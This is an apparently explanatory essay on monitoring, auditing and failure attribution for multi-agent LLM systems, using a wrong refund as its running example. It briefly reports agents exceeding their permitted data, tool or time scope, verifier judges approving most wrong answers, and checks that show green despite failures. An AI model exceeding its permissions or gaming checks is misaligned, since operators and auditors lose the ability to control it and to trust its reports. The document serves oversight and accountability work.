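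The recorded durations may also be wrong. Creadore and Woakz found a 99th percentile of 2,147,483,647 milliseconds for Praxa's tool calls, which is nearly 25 days and the largest number the database field could hold. The client had abandoned 121 calls whose clocks kept running, and these made up 1.4% of the recorded durations, enough to set the 99th percentile. Among completed calls, the figure was about 38 seconds. Deleting the 121 calls would hide a problem, so a panel should count abandoned calls separately. Another 448 of the 8,843 calls had no recorded duration, which leaves the share that finished within any given time uncertain by about five percentage points.

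The latency panel should show time spent waiting for a person's approval separately, so that delays in approval aren't attributed to the agent. It should link to a run near the 95th percentile, with its critical path marked, and to a typical run of the same kind.

### Four kinds of drift

Input drift is a change in the requests, such as a rush of opened electronics after Christmas. Behaviour drift is a change in what the agents do with similar requests, and quality drift is a change in how often their decisions are right. Model-version drift is a change in the model served under the same name. Engineers need to tell these apart because they require different responses, and a post-Christmas rush may require none.

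A common measure of change in a distribution is the population stability index (PSI), which engineers took over from the monitoring of conventional machine-learning models. If *eᵢ* is the share of category *i* in a reference period and *aᵢ* is its share now, then

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) · ln(aᵢ / eᵢ).

Suppose the shop applies it to the tools its agents call:

| Tool | Reference share | Current share | Contribution |
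|---|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | 60% | 45% | −0.15 × ln 0.75 = 0.043 |
| Policy search | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Handover to an employee | 10% | 25% | 0.15 × ln 2.5 = 0.137 |

The total is about 0.18. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.1 mean little change and values above 0.25 mean a large change, so this result is worth investigating. The handover row contributes most to the total, so the panel should link to recent runs that ended in a handover and to similar requests from the reference period.

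The rule of thumb does not account for sample size. With three categories and no real change, chance alone produces an average index of roughly 2 × (1/*n* + 1/*m*), where *n* and *m* are the numbers of calls in the two periods. That comes to 0.2 with 20 calls in each period, and 0.004 with 1,000. The index also does not distinguish changes in the requests from changes in the agents' behaviour. If the agents always hand reports of damaged goods to an employee and more customers report damage, handovers will rise even though the agents behave as before. Computing the index separately for each type of request removes much of this confusion.

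When the shop itself changes something, it can remove the confusion by giving the old and new versions the same requests. *RADE* (2026) defines behavioural drift between two versions as the probability that they choose different outcomes for a request, such as answering, abstaining or passing it to a person. *RADE* treats a difference as a reason to inspect the request, since the new outcome may be better. For refunds, the measure would miss a change in the amount, such as from 40 euros to 90 euros, because both count as the outcome "pay".

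Changes on the provider's side are harder to see. Providers offer model names tied to a fixed version, but few outsiders check whether the model behind such a name stays the same, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). Some providers return the probabilities the model gave to possible next words. By comparing these over time, the paper's method could detect a change as small as one step of further training. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats the problem as a statistical test in which an operator must balance false alarms, missed changes and the cost of the test queries.

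Neither test shows whether a change made refunds better or worse. *Measuring Agents in Production* reports that some teams kept old models running beside new ones because upgrades had broken their agents.

### Drift in deployed agents

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes a single stability score for multi-agent systems. The score combines twelve measures, including tool choice, the number of messages per handover and the rate of human intervention, and triggers an alarm when it stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions. Rath reports that drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and that task success was 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in drifting ones. These results all come from 847 simulated workflows. They show how the score would behave if agents decayed as the simulation assumes, but they are not evidence that real agents decay this way.

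Two accounts of faults in Anthropic's products are more informative about real systems. *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a routing error in August 2025 that sent 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong servers. A routine change then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline in quality, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. Two other bugs overlapped with this one, so users' reports seemed to contradict each other. Privacy controls also limited which conversations the engineers could read.

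Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar case from spring 2026. Anthropic had reduced the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once been idle for an hour, and added an instruction to write less. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic's internal use and evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of testing, but one evaluation in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop.

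The deletion bug also caused cache misses, which showed up in the cost figures. Anthropic believes these misses made some users reach their usage limits faster than expected. This supports the operators' case, although the cost figures indicated a caching problem rather than an agent that had forgotten its reasons. A test for model-version drift would have missed the bug because the fault was in the software around the model.

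Both cases suggest that operators should split their figures by software version, platform and type of session, because a 20-point fall in quality in 5% of sessions lowers the overall figure by only one point.

### Quality scores from LLM judges

Plotting quality requires deciding which results were right. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, 74% of the practitioners who described their methods used human checks and 52% used LLM judges. LLM judges are cheap enough to score every run, but they are imperfect. In the health-checkup study, four judge models agreed with the human evaluators on 73% to 90% of comparisons, while the two evaluators agreed with each other on 92%. The evaluators had no clinical training, so even full agreement with them would not have shown that the advice was medically sound.

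A judge that approves too readily also hides drift. If it approves a share *r* of the right answers and a share *w* of the wrong ones, its score changes by only (r − w) times any change in true accuracy. The verifier agent in the experiments by Sourati and colleagues approved 87% of the wrong answers from the strongest group of models. If a dashboard's judge did the same and approved 97% of the right ones, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% would lower its score from 96% to 95%, a change few engineers would investigate.

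Scoring the agents' procedure is no substitute. In the same experiments, using several agents raised the strongest models' score for taking the expected steps by 11.2 points, while their accuracy fell by 5 points. An operator can limit these problems by having the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of runs with known answers. If those scores change, the judge has drifted.

### Compliance

The compliance panel counts whether the system followed its own rules, and in some industries the law requires the records behind it. For the shop, it might contain six measures:

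| Measure | Calculation | What a good figure can still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Complete traces | payments with an unbroken trace ÷ payments in the bank's records | a complete record of a wrong payment |
| Approvals | payments approved in advance ÷ payments that needed approval | a manager who approves without reading |
| Permission checks | tool calls with a logged check ÷ all tool calls | permissions that are too broad |
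| Policy violations | runs that broke a written rule ÷ runs tested against it | harm that no rule covers |
| Redaction failures | fake card numbers found in storage ÷ fake card numbers planted | personal details of another kind |
| Log gaps | missing sequence numbers ÷ numbers issued | messages cut short before storage |

The top row uses the bank's records because some spans never reach storage. A panel that counted payments from the traces alone would leave an unrecorded payment out of both the numerator and the denominator and show 100%. Most of these measures should link to the exact run that broke the rule. An unrecorded payment has no trace to link to, so the panel has to point to the bank's entry instead.

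Violations can also persist without any change for an alarm to detect. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) uses "drift" to mean that agents exceed their permission to use certain data or tools, or go beyond the permitted scope or period, rather than that their behavior changes over time. The researchers ran each task four times. For every model, the overall rate of violations varied by less than 0.02 between sets of runs, and tasks that produced any violation did so in about 83% to 86% of their runs. The overall rate would be a flat line on a dashboard, so an operator would need an alarm on the level of violations as well as on changes, and would learn more from a breakdown by type of task.

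A check can report zero failures when some tests have failed, if it exempts those tests. Creadore and Woakz found that Praxa's test report showed no release-blocking failures, although 27 of its 139 cases had failed. The developers had marked all 27 as known gaps, which the release check ignored. The report was accurate by its own rules, but someone who saw only the green light could easily have concluded that every case passed.

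A green compliance panel shows that the checks ran and found no breach of the rules they tested. A decision can pass these checks and still be wrong, because they may not cover the facts it depends on. For example, a permission check can confirm that the payments agent is allowed to send 90 euros, but not that the shop owes the customer that amount.

### When to raise an alarm

Chen and colleagues describe a monitor at Microsoft that raises an alarm when more than 4% of a service's calls fail within 60 minutes. This threshold suits a busy service, but a shop that handles 20 refunds an hour would exceed it with a single failure. If 1% of the shop's runs normally fail, the alarm would go off in about 18% of hours, and engineers would soon learn to ignore it. At Microsoft, 11.0% of generative AI incidents were false alarms, compared with 3.8% of incidents in other services.

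Rath proposes raising an alarm only after several bad periods in a row, which reduces false alarms but delays real ones. The protection is weaker than it looks when the periods overlap, because the same bad stretch then counts several times.

Cost alarms have to allow for ordinary variation. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that token use varied by a factor of about 1.34 when an agent repeated a task with identical instructions. In the experiments by Bai and colleagues, the most expensive of four attempts typically cost twice as much as the cheapest, and some runs used up to 30 times as many tokens as others on the same task. An alarm on any single run that costs a third more than usual would therefore go off often during normal operation. An average over 100 runs varies only about a tenth as much as a single run, so a rise of a third in that average would probably reflect a real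 change. A separate hard limit on each run can stop the rare run that loops forever.

### The refund on the dashboard

On the day the shop paid 90 euros instead of 40, all four panels would probably have looked normal. The run used the usual number of tokens and took the usual time. Token costs don't include the 50 euros the shop lost, and if the shop counts every completed payment as a success, the run improved the cost per success.

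The drift panel would also have shown nothing unusual. The policy agent ran its usual search and the planner made its usual calls, so each tool's share of calls stayed the same. An LLM judge that read the transcript would have seen the old policy there, and might well have approved a payment that matched it. On the compliance panel, the trace was complete, the payments agent had permission to pay, and no rule required approval for a payment of 90 euros.

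A business metric is more likely to reveal the mistake. If ten of the week's 1,000 refunds were 50 euros too high, the average refund rose by only 50 cents, which is too little to notice. But among opened headphones, each wrong refund was 100% of the price instead of 44%, which an engineer would notice if the shop plotted that ratio by product and condition. This works only if the earlier refunds were correct. If the policy agent has retrieved the old document since the system went live, the reference period contains the same mistake and there is no change to detect.

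The most direct alarm would flag every run that retrieves a policy the shop has replaced. It would have caught this refund and linked to step 3. To set it up, an employee would have to mark old policies as replaced, and the shop would have to record which documents each search returns. But an employee who had thought of outdated policies would more likely have deleted them. The link to step 3 also wouldn't show which of the two 90-euro figures the planner had used.

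## The audit view: a complete record as the account of a decision

A dashboard suits an engineer overseeing thousands of runs, but an auditor, a regulator or a customer with a complaint usually cares about one. They want to know who did what in that run, on which data and under whose authority, with some assurance that nobody has altered the record since. On the audit view, a record that establishes all this is the explanation, whether or not anyone understands the model.

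The argument comes from the way people already hold organisations to account. A financial auditor can show that a clerk paid an invoice twice without explaining how the clerk's brain works. The shop's auditor can likewise show that the policy agent retrieved an outdated document, that an employee had left it in the document store, and that the payments agent had permission to pay. These findings are enough to correct the customer's account and probably enough to decide who should have removed the document.

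The audit view is more convincing as a way to assign responsibility than as a way to fix the system. The refund was 50 euros too high regardless of which of the two 90-euro figures the planner used. But even a perfect record doesn't show which figure it used, so the auditor can't promise that deleting the old policy will prevent the next wrong refund.

Many companies have yet to reach even this standard. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the consultancy Deloitte in which 74% of companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, while 21% had a mature system for governing them. Deloitte counts audit trails that record complete sequences of agent actions among the essentials.

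It is hard to tell from a technical log who had authority over a decision. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that tool calls, timestamps and model versions are not enough where people and AI systems share the work, because many failures come from unclear roles and poor handovers. It proposes a log that also records transfers of authority, when a person reviewed the work, and who owned the final decision. One of its examples is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's wrong advice about fares. A log of the chatbot's model calls would not have shown who at the airline had let it describe the refund rules. The proposal rests on that case and an invented hiring process, so it remains untested in a working company.

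### What the AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes part of the audit view law. Its main record-keeping duties apply to "high-risk" systems, many of which Annex III lists by use. The list includes assessing a person's creditworthiness but not deciding refunds for headphones. Suppose the shop also sells on credit and has a similar team of agents assess each applicant. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. A shop that built its own agents would be both.

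| Provision | Duty | Who must comply | Start date for Annex III systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | build in automatic logging for the system's lifetime | provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 18 | keep technical documentation for ten years | provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 19 and 26 | keep logs for at least six months | provider and deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 21 | give authorities access to logs on a reasoned request | provider | 2 December 2027 |
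| Article 73 | investigate serious incidents without disturbing the evidence | provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 86 | explain an individual decision to the person affected | deployer | 2 August 2026 |

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires logs to allow a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". They must capture events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, help monitor the system once it is on the market, and help the deployer monitor its operation. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, and not for credit systems. Logs for remote biometric identification must include the times of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

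Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, looked for the missing detail in the technical standards meant to supplement the Act. The Commission's request to the standards bodies devotes 32 words to logging and requires the standard to cover everything in Article 12. The draft standard, prEN 18229-1, was under consultation until 20 August 2026, but it is not public and may require more than the Act does. Mahale also notes that the words "agent", "multi-agent" and "orchestration" do not appear in the Act's provisions on documentation and records. A provider might therefore try to comply with a log that records each application and its outcome but nothing that passed between the agents. A regulator could reply that such a log is not "appropriate" for a multi-agent system, but the Act's text leaves this unclear.

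The required retention period is longer for general descriptions of a system than for records of particular decisions. Under the text published by the Council of the European Union, the provider must keep the technical documentation, which describes how the components fit together, until ten years after the system goes on the market. Only the logs show what happened to one applicant, and they must be kept for at least six months. Both provider and deployer need to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If one company runs the planner, another the credit database and a third the model, none of them has to keep logs of the whole run. Financial institutions instead keep the logs as part of their records under financial services law.

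### An explanation without a log

The start dates in the table leave a sixteen-month gap in which people have a right to an explanation but the AI Act does not require anyone to keep the log that could support it. The Act's logging duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. It did not change the date for Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation.

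Suppose the shop refuses an applicant credit in October 2026. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the applicant can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Without a log, an employee can write a plausible answer from the system's general design, such as that it weighs income against existing debts. Neither the applicant nor an authority could then check whether the agents used the right income, or used income at all. The problem will shrink in December 2027, but an applicant who complains after seven months may still find that the shop has lawfully deleted the log.

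Article 86 also requires less than a full log could provide. Mahale points out that it covers the system's role and the substance of the decision, but not how the system arrived at its output. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the umbrella group of European consumer organisations, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. By that standard, "your income was too low" is inadequate without the figure the agents used, because the applicant can't spot an error such as a missing zero.

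It is uncertain how many people can use the right before December 2027. Article 86 covers high-risk systems, but the European Union also deferred the section of the Act that classifies systems as high-risk. The amended Article 111 exempts most systems already in service before the new date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A lender with an older system could therefore argue that Article 86 doesn't bind it. The best reply is that legislators who wanted to suspend Article 86 would probably have named it along with the three sections they postponed. Mahale treats the right as in force for credit decisions.

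### The contrast with data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, focuses on the rights of the person affected rather than on the system. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it permits such decisions, it generally lets the person demand human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The GDPR does not prescribe agent logs, but the organisation is responsible for demonstrating that it complied, even if a record is missing.

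In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this information must include. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer had a right to understand which personal data the process had used and how, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that an organisation could explain how far different data would have changed the result.

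A log can support the list of data. The court's suggestion requires more than a log, because "with 200 euros more income you would have got the contract" is a prediction about a run that never took place. The organisation can calculate the result if it uses a fixed formula, but if it uses a team of agents that may decide differently on identical input, it would have to run the case again with the higher income, probably many times.

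The two rights overlap, and Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, concludes that Article 86 may have limited practical impact because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR. Article 86 may matter most where an employee genuinely weighs the agents' advice before deciding, since Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions made without such human involvement.

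### Making alterations visible

An organisation that has to explain a costly mistake may be tempted to improve the log. Hash chains make such changes detectable. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different string, and with a sound function such as SHA-256 nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. The shop can use one as follows:

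1. The logging software writes the first entry, *e*₁, and stores its hash, *h*₁.
2. For each later entry *eᵢ*, the software joins the previous hash to the new entry and hashes the two together: *hᵢ* = H(*hᵢ*₋₁ ‖ *eᵢ*).
3. At regular intervals, the shop lodges the latest hash with an outside party, such as a regulator or a timestamping service.
4. An auditor later recalculates the whole chain from the entries and compares the result with the lodged hash.

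Suppose an employee edits the entry for step 3 of the refund so that the policy agent appears to have retrieved the current policy. The hash of that entry changes, and so does every hash after it. An employee with full access to the log could recalculate them all to make the chain consistent again, but it would no longer match the hash held outside the shop, which the shop can't change. In 1995, the company Surety began publishing such hashes among the small notices in the *New York Times*, which put copies where no insider could alter them.

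A match proves that the entries are the same as when the shop lodged the hash, but the shop could have rewritten them before then. If it lodges a hash every midnight, an employee who notices a wrong payment at noon has twelve hours to change the day's entries. Lodging hashes more often shortens this window. A mismatch shows that somebody changed the log but doesn't restore the original text, so the shop also needs copies elsewhere.

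The chain does not guarantee that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If a bug records "approval granted" for every payment, the chain will preserve the false approvals. The chain also does not show that the log is complete. A tool call that the software never recorded leaves no gap, because each new entry attaches to the last recorded one.

An auditor needs a source that the shop doesn't control to catch false or missing entries. The bank's records, which the compliance panel already uses to find missing payments, can also show that 90 euros left the account when the log records 40. Agents on separate machines can keep separate chains and each record the hash of every message they send or receive, so that a message missing from one chain still appears in the other. This helps less if the same faulty software writes both chains. No outside party observes an internal event such as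 the planner comparing two dates.

Mahale proposes a specification for agent records that would require providers to store each step's input and output or commit to them by hash. Without that commitment, a company could reconstruct a convenient version of the record after a complaint, and nobody could refute it.

### Following the data through the run

An auditor with an unaltered list of spans must still work out how information travelled, because the trace tree links each span only to its caller. A provenance graph records the flow of information directly. PROV, a standard the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, builds such graphs from three kinds of node. Entities include documents and messages. Activities are operations that use or produce entities. Agents, in the standard's broader sense, are the people, organisations or programs that bear responsibility. Links between nodes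 have names such as `used`, `wasGeneratedBy` and `actedOnBehalfOf`.

*PROV-AGENT* (2025), by Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, extends the standard to AI agents. It treats an agent as one kind of responsible party, tool runs and model calls as activities, and prompts and responses as entities. The agents' work therefore appears in the same graph as the ordinary programs and data around it. The team's open-source software captures these links while a workflow runs. They tried it on an industrial 3D printing workflow that ran across local devices, cloud servers and supercomputers, where an agent's bad decision could affect later stages.

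For the refund, an auditor would begin at the payment and follow the links backwards:

payment → instruction to pay → planner's model call → policy agent's message → model call → retrieved text → old policy (`doc_456`)

A second branch leads from the planner's model call to the order, with its price of 90 euros. The auditor can also search forwards from `doc_456` to every payment downstream. This would give the shop a list of customers to check, which the dashboard could not provide. The list would probably be too long, because it would include customers who returned unopened goods, for which both policies may grant the same refund.

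If the software records who acted on whose behalf, the graph also shows the chain of authority from the payments agent to the planner and then to the shop. Somebody has to supply those links, because software can't infer a manager's permission from a tool call.

The main weakness is that `used` means only that the model call received the message. Both 90-euro figures meet that condition, so the graph does not explain the planner's choice between them. Long runs make this worse. If an agent rereads its whole history at every step, each step links to all the earlier ones. A run of 50 steps then has 50 × 49 ÷ 2 = 1,225 such links, and a search backwards from the last step returns everything. The graph can still rule out documents that have no path to the payment. Estimating how much a connected document mattered requires a further experiment, and the record has to preserve enough of the run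 to make one possible.

### Personal data, secrets and deletion

A complete record of a credit decision contains the applicant's income, debts and address, and perhaps a remark about an illness that explains a missed payment. It may also contain passwords and the shop's rules for detecting fraud. Complete logging therefore creates a collection of data that thieves would want and that the shop has to justify under the GDPR. The shop may keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires, and people can in many cases demand its erasure.

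The AI Act doesn't override these rules. Its six-month minimum applies unless other law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. The GDPR allows an organisation to refuse erasure where it needs the data to meet a legal obligation or to defend a legal claim. Because the AI Act's logging rules have been postponed until December 2027, a company can't cite them before then as a legal obligation to keep an applicant's data, and has to find another ground. Mahale would like companies to keep execution records for as long as the technical documentation, up to ten years, but doesn't resolve how this would fit with the GDPR's limits on storage.

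One technical reply is to store the text separately and keep only a hash of each prompt and answer in the chain. When an applicant demands erasure, the shop deletes the text and the chain remains intact. A plain hash doesn't protect short texts, however, because they are easy to guess. If a text contains only an amount of up to 1,000 euros, there are about 100,000 possibilities in cents, and a laptop can hash them all in under a second. The shop should therefore add a long random number to each text before hashing it, store that number with the text and delete both together. The rest of the log entry must not identify the applicant either, and the shop has to ensure that copies in backups and at suppliers are also deleted.

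After the deletion, the shop can still prove that an entry existed at that point in the chain, but not what it contained. If an applicant asks for erasure and later complains, the deletion may have removed the best evidence for the complaint.

Redaction, which removes sensitive details and keeps the rest, can do similar damage without anyone noticing. Suppose the agents refused an applicant because they associated a postcode with unpaid debts. A filter that strips addresses from the log would remove the postcode, and someone reading the remaining text might conclude that income decided the matter. Redaction is especially likely to hamper complaints about discrimination, because the evidence often includes names, nationalities and addresses, which such filters are designed to remove. The shop could replace each postcode with a consistent label. An auditor could then see that applicants with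 label 17 fared badly, but would need the original postcode to find out that label 17 is a poor district.

Tiered access preserves the information but limits who can see it. Engineers might see only timings and tool names, auditors the redacted text, and a few authorised people the original, with each viewing of the original logged. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*, a practical guide to the AI Act, advises providers to define who can access logs and under what conditions. The judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* applies a similar idea to trade secrets. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

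This arrangement leaves the person with the complaint in the lowest tier. Article 86 entitles the applicant to an explanation from the shop, but only the authorities can access the provider's logs under Article 21. Anyone with access still has to read the trace and judge which parts mattered. Wang and colleagues warn that even detailed logs "do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence" for the conclusions people draw from them.

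## The transcript view: finding the cause by reading the trace

An auditor with a complete, unaltered trace of the wrong refund still has to decide which of the six steps mattered. People who hold the transcript view think careful reading is usually enough. Agents coordinate in ordinary language, so many of their mistakes appear in the log as readable text, such as an outdated document or a misread number. A reader who knows what the system was supposed to do should be able to tell which agent went wrong and at which step.

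Reading the trace requires no copy of the shop's database and no second payment to a customer, and it works on a run from last year whose software no longer exists. It is also cheap. In *CoEvo-RSI*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model to diagnose failed runs. One pass over the 184 logs of Who&When, a widely used benchmark, cost about 16 cents, or less than a tenth of a cent per log. The same pass with a larger model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, cost $3.55, or about two cents per log. An imperfect diagnosis can still help. *AgenTracer* (2026) describes a model trained to read traces, whose feedback raised the performance of existing multi-agent systems by 4.8% to 14.2%.

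### What the reader has to find

The usual formal definition of failure attribution comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, the paper that introduced Who&When. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Let τ[i,t] be the run that would have followed if agent *i* had acted correctly at step *t*. The candidates are then

C(τ) = {(i, t) : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ[i,t]) = 0},

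and the decisive step is the candidate with the smallest *t*. In the refund run, steps 3 and 5 are both candidates, and step 3 is decisive because it came earlier.

The definition refers to runs that never took place, so a reader who has only τ must imagine τ[i,t]. The set of candidates for the decisive step can also be empty. If a run contains two mistakes and either alone would have made it fail, correcting only one doesn't prevent the failure. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) handles this case by choosing the step whose correction would reduce the failure most, which requires measuring degrees of failure.

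### Three ways to read a log

Zhang and colleagues tested three procedures in which a language model reads a failed run:

- All at once: the model receives the whole log and names an agent and a step in a single answer.
- Step by step: the model sees the log up to step 1, then up to step 2, and so on. Each time it judges whether the latest step was the decisive mistake, and it stops at the first yes.
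- Binary search: the model judges which half of the log contains the mistake, then receives only that half, and repeats this until one step is left.

For a run of *n* equally long steps, reading the whole trace at once requires processing *n* steps of text. Binary search requires about 2*n*, because *n* + *n*/2 + *n*/4 + … approaches that total. Step-by-step reading can require *n*(*n* + 1)/2, or 1,275 steps of text for a run of 50, although cached input makes rereading the earlier steps cheaper.

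The procedures could easily give different answers on the refund. A model that reads the whole trace at once can connect the policy's date with the payment. A model that reads step by step has no sign at step 3 that anything is wrong with the refund policy, so it may well continue and flag an error only when the planner skips the date check at step 5. A binary search starts by having the model choose whether the mistake lies in steps 1 to 3 or steps 4 to 6. If the model detects the skipped check, it will choose the later half and cannot return to step 3.

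### Results in 2025 and 2026

Researchers score readers by agent accuracy, the share of runs in which the reader names the labelled agent, and by step accuracy, the share in which it names the exact step. In 2025, the best agent accuracy on Who&When was 53.5%, from reading the whole trace at once, and the best step accuracy was 14.2%, from reading step by step. Each figure is an average over four conditions, because Zhang and colleagues tested both parts of the benchmark with and without showing the reader the correct answer to the task. Across those conditions, the step accuracy of step-by-step reading ranged from 7.0% to 25.5%.

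The logs are less varied than Zhang and colleagues' count of 127 multi-agent systems suggests. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), 126 runs come from teams that a program called CaptainAgent assembled automatically, and the other 58 come from a single hand-built system, Magentic-One. The runs also differ in length, and step accuracy is much lower on long ones. *DCFA* cites around 15% for logs of ten steps and almost zero for logs approaching a hundred.

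By autumn 2026, the best results were much higher. On the automatically assembled teams, the highest published step accuracy was 51.6%, according to Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. On the Magentic-One runs, *ReCast* (2026), which trains a model to represent individual steps for this purpose, reached 33.3%. Most of the other figures in this table come from the comparison by Su and colleagues:

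| Reader | Step accuracy, Magentic-One | Step accuracy, automatic teams |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, step by step (2025) | 7.0–8.8% | 15.3–25.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max, plain reading | 12.1% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, plain reading | 10.3% | 22.2% |
| *DCFA* with GPT-5 | 24.1% | 47.6% |
| *CoEvo-RSI*, small trained model | 29.3% | 44.7% |
| *ReCast* | 33.3% | 45.4% |

Newer models that only read the log find the step that caused the failure about as often as GPT-4o did. Gains have come instead from training and from the procedure around the model. A structured method called FALAT reached 25.9% and 46.0% with MiniMax-2.5, while MiniMax-M3 reached 10.3% and 17.5% by plain reading. The comparison doesn't include plain reading by the strongest models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. There are also only 58 Magentic-One runs, so a four-point difference on them is about two runs.

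Finding the responsible agent is easier than finding the step. The best agent accuracy in the same comparison was about 68% on both parts of the benchmark. With similar results, a reader of the shop's traces would usually know which agent's instructions to inspect but would often pick the wrong step in its work.

### Giving the reader more to read

Some of these failures occur because the logs are incomplete. Who&When records each agent's output but not its input. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of its 184 failures from such logs. In April 2026 they released TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs from three systems that includes each agent's full input, instructions and tool logs.

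The best method that only read these traces was an agent that searched the trace for what it needed. It identified the right component in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%. When Chen and colleagues removed the inputs and the descriptions of the system, accuracy fell to 54% and 17%. They report this as relative gains of 22% and 76% from full traces. The absolute differences, about 12 and 13 percentage points, are still large, and they come from information that OpenTelemetry's default settings leave out. At the shop, a reader can learn whether checking the date was the planner's job only from the planner's instructions.

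These figures also come from tests in which the reader knew the correct answer to the task. Without it, accuracy on TraceElephant dropped to 59.1% for agents and 26.1% for steps. Someone who reads the refund trace without knowing about the newer policy also lacks the correct answer.

Readers can even struggle to tell whether a run failed. Naagarajan and Streif had a language model judge runs from τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated airline and retail customers. The judge called 99% of the runs failures, and the probabilities it gave separated failed runs from successful ones no better than chance. Success in τ-bench depends on the final state of a database, and successful and failed conversations can both end with the same polite handover to a human.

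### Recognising the kind of failure

Readers are better at identifying the kind of failure than its location, so a shared list of kinds is useful. The best known is MAST, by Cemri and colleagues. As *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) summarises it, MAST distinguishes 14 failure modes across more than 1,600 traces of multi-agent systems, and breakdowns in coordination and flaws in system design are as harmful as individual models' errors. Knowing the kind of failure would often be enough for the shop. A reader who concludes that nobody verified the document can recommend a date check, whether they blame step 3 or step 5.

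Exact step accuracy is also harsh on guesses that are only slightly off. In *VERSE*, some of the injected faults removed something from the run, for instance by making the agent finish too early. In all 169 traces with that fault, the reader named the message immediately after the injection point. The exact score counts all of these answers as wrong, but an engineer who opened the trace there would see the problem at once.

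### Where two readers differ

Step accuracy measures agreement with a label, and people disagree about the labels too. The annotators of Who&When were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their judgments. For TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues measured agreement between independent expert annotators at 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experts then discussed the uncertain cases and settled on a label. So a model that matched every final label would still disagree with many of the individual judgments behind them.

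Part of the disagreement concerns what "decisive" means. Applied to the refund, the definitions from three papers lead to three different steps:

| Definition of the decisive step | Step in the refund run |
|---|---|
| Who&When: the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run | 3: the policy agent retrieves the old policy |
| TraceElephant: if a later agent has the job of catching the error, the step where that agent misses it | 5: the planner skips the date check |
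| Naagarajan and Streif: the earliest change to the database that puts the correct result out of reach | 6: the payments agent pays |

Two readers could agree on every fact in the trace and still blame different agents if one uses the Who&When definition and the other uses TraceElephant's. If the planner's instructions do not mention checking documents, a reader using TraceElephant's definition would trace the failure back to step 3.

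An experiment by Naagarajan and Streif suggests that such differences account for much of the apparent poor reading. On one set of τ-bench airline runs, a model named the labelled step 41% of the time. Most of these failures were omissions, in which the agent stopped before finishing the task. The label marked the point where it stopped. When the researchers told the model about this convention, its accuracy rose to 85%. On runs by a larger agent, the model's accuracy rose from 5% to 31%.

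### The last-step shortcut

The same convention makes it possible to score well without reading the trace. An agent that gives up usually does so at the end, so the label is nearly always on the last step. On three sets of τ-bench runs where omissions dominate, a rule that always names the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, and every reader that Naagarajan and Streif tested on them did worse. The 96% is for the retail tasks, which resemble the shop's work.

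Naagarajan and Streif then replayed the database changes in 596 failed runs and found that only 66 (11.1%) had a step that put the correct result out of reach. On the failures where they could verify such a step, the last-step rule's accuracy fell nearly to that of random guessing. For most of the other failures, the label marks where the agent stopped, and it's doubtful whether a single "decisive step" is the right thing to look for.

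They propose reporting each reader's gain over the best rule that uses position alone:

L = Acc(f) − A_pos,

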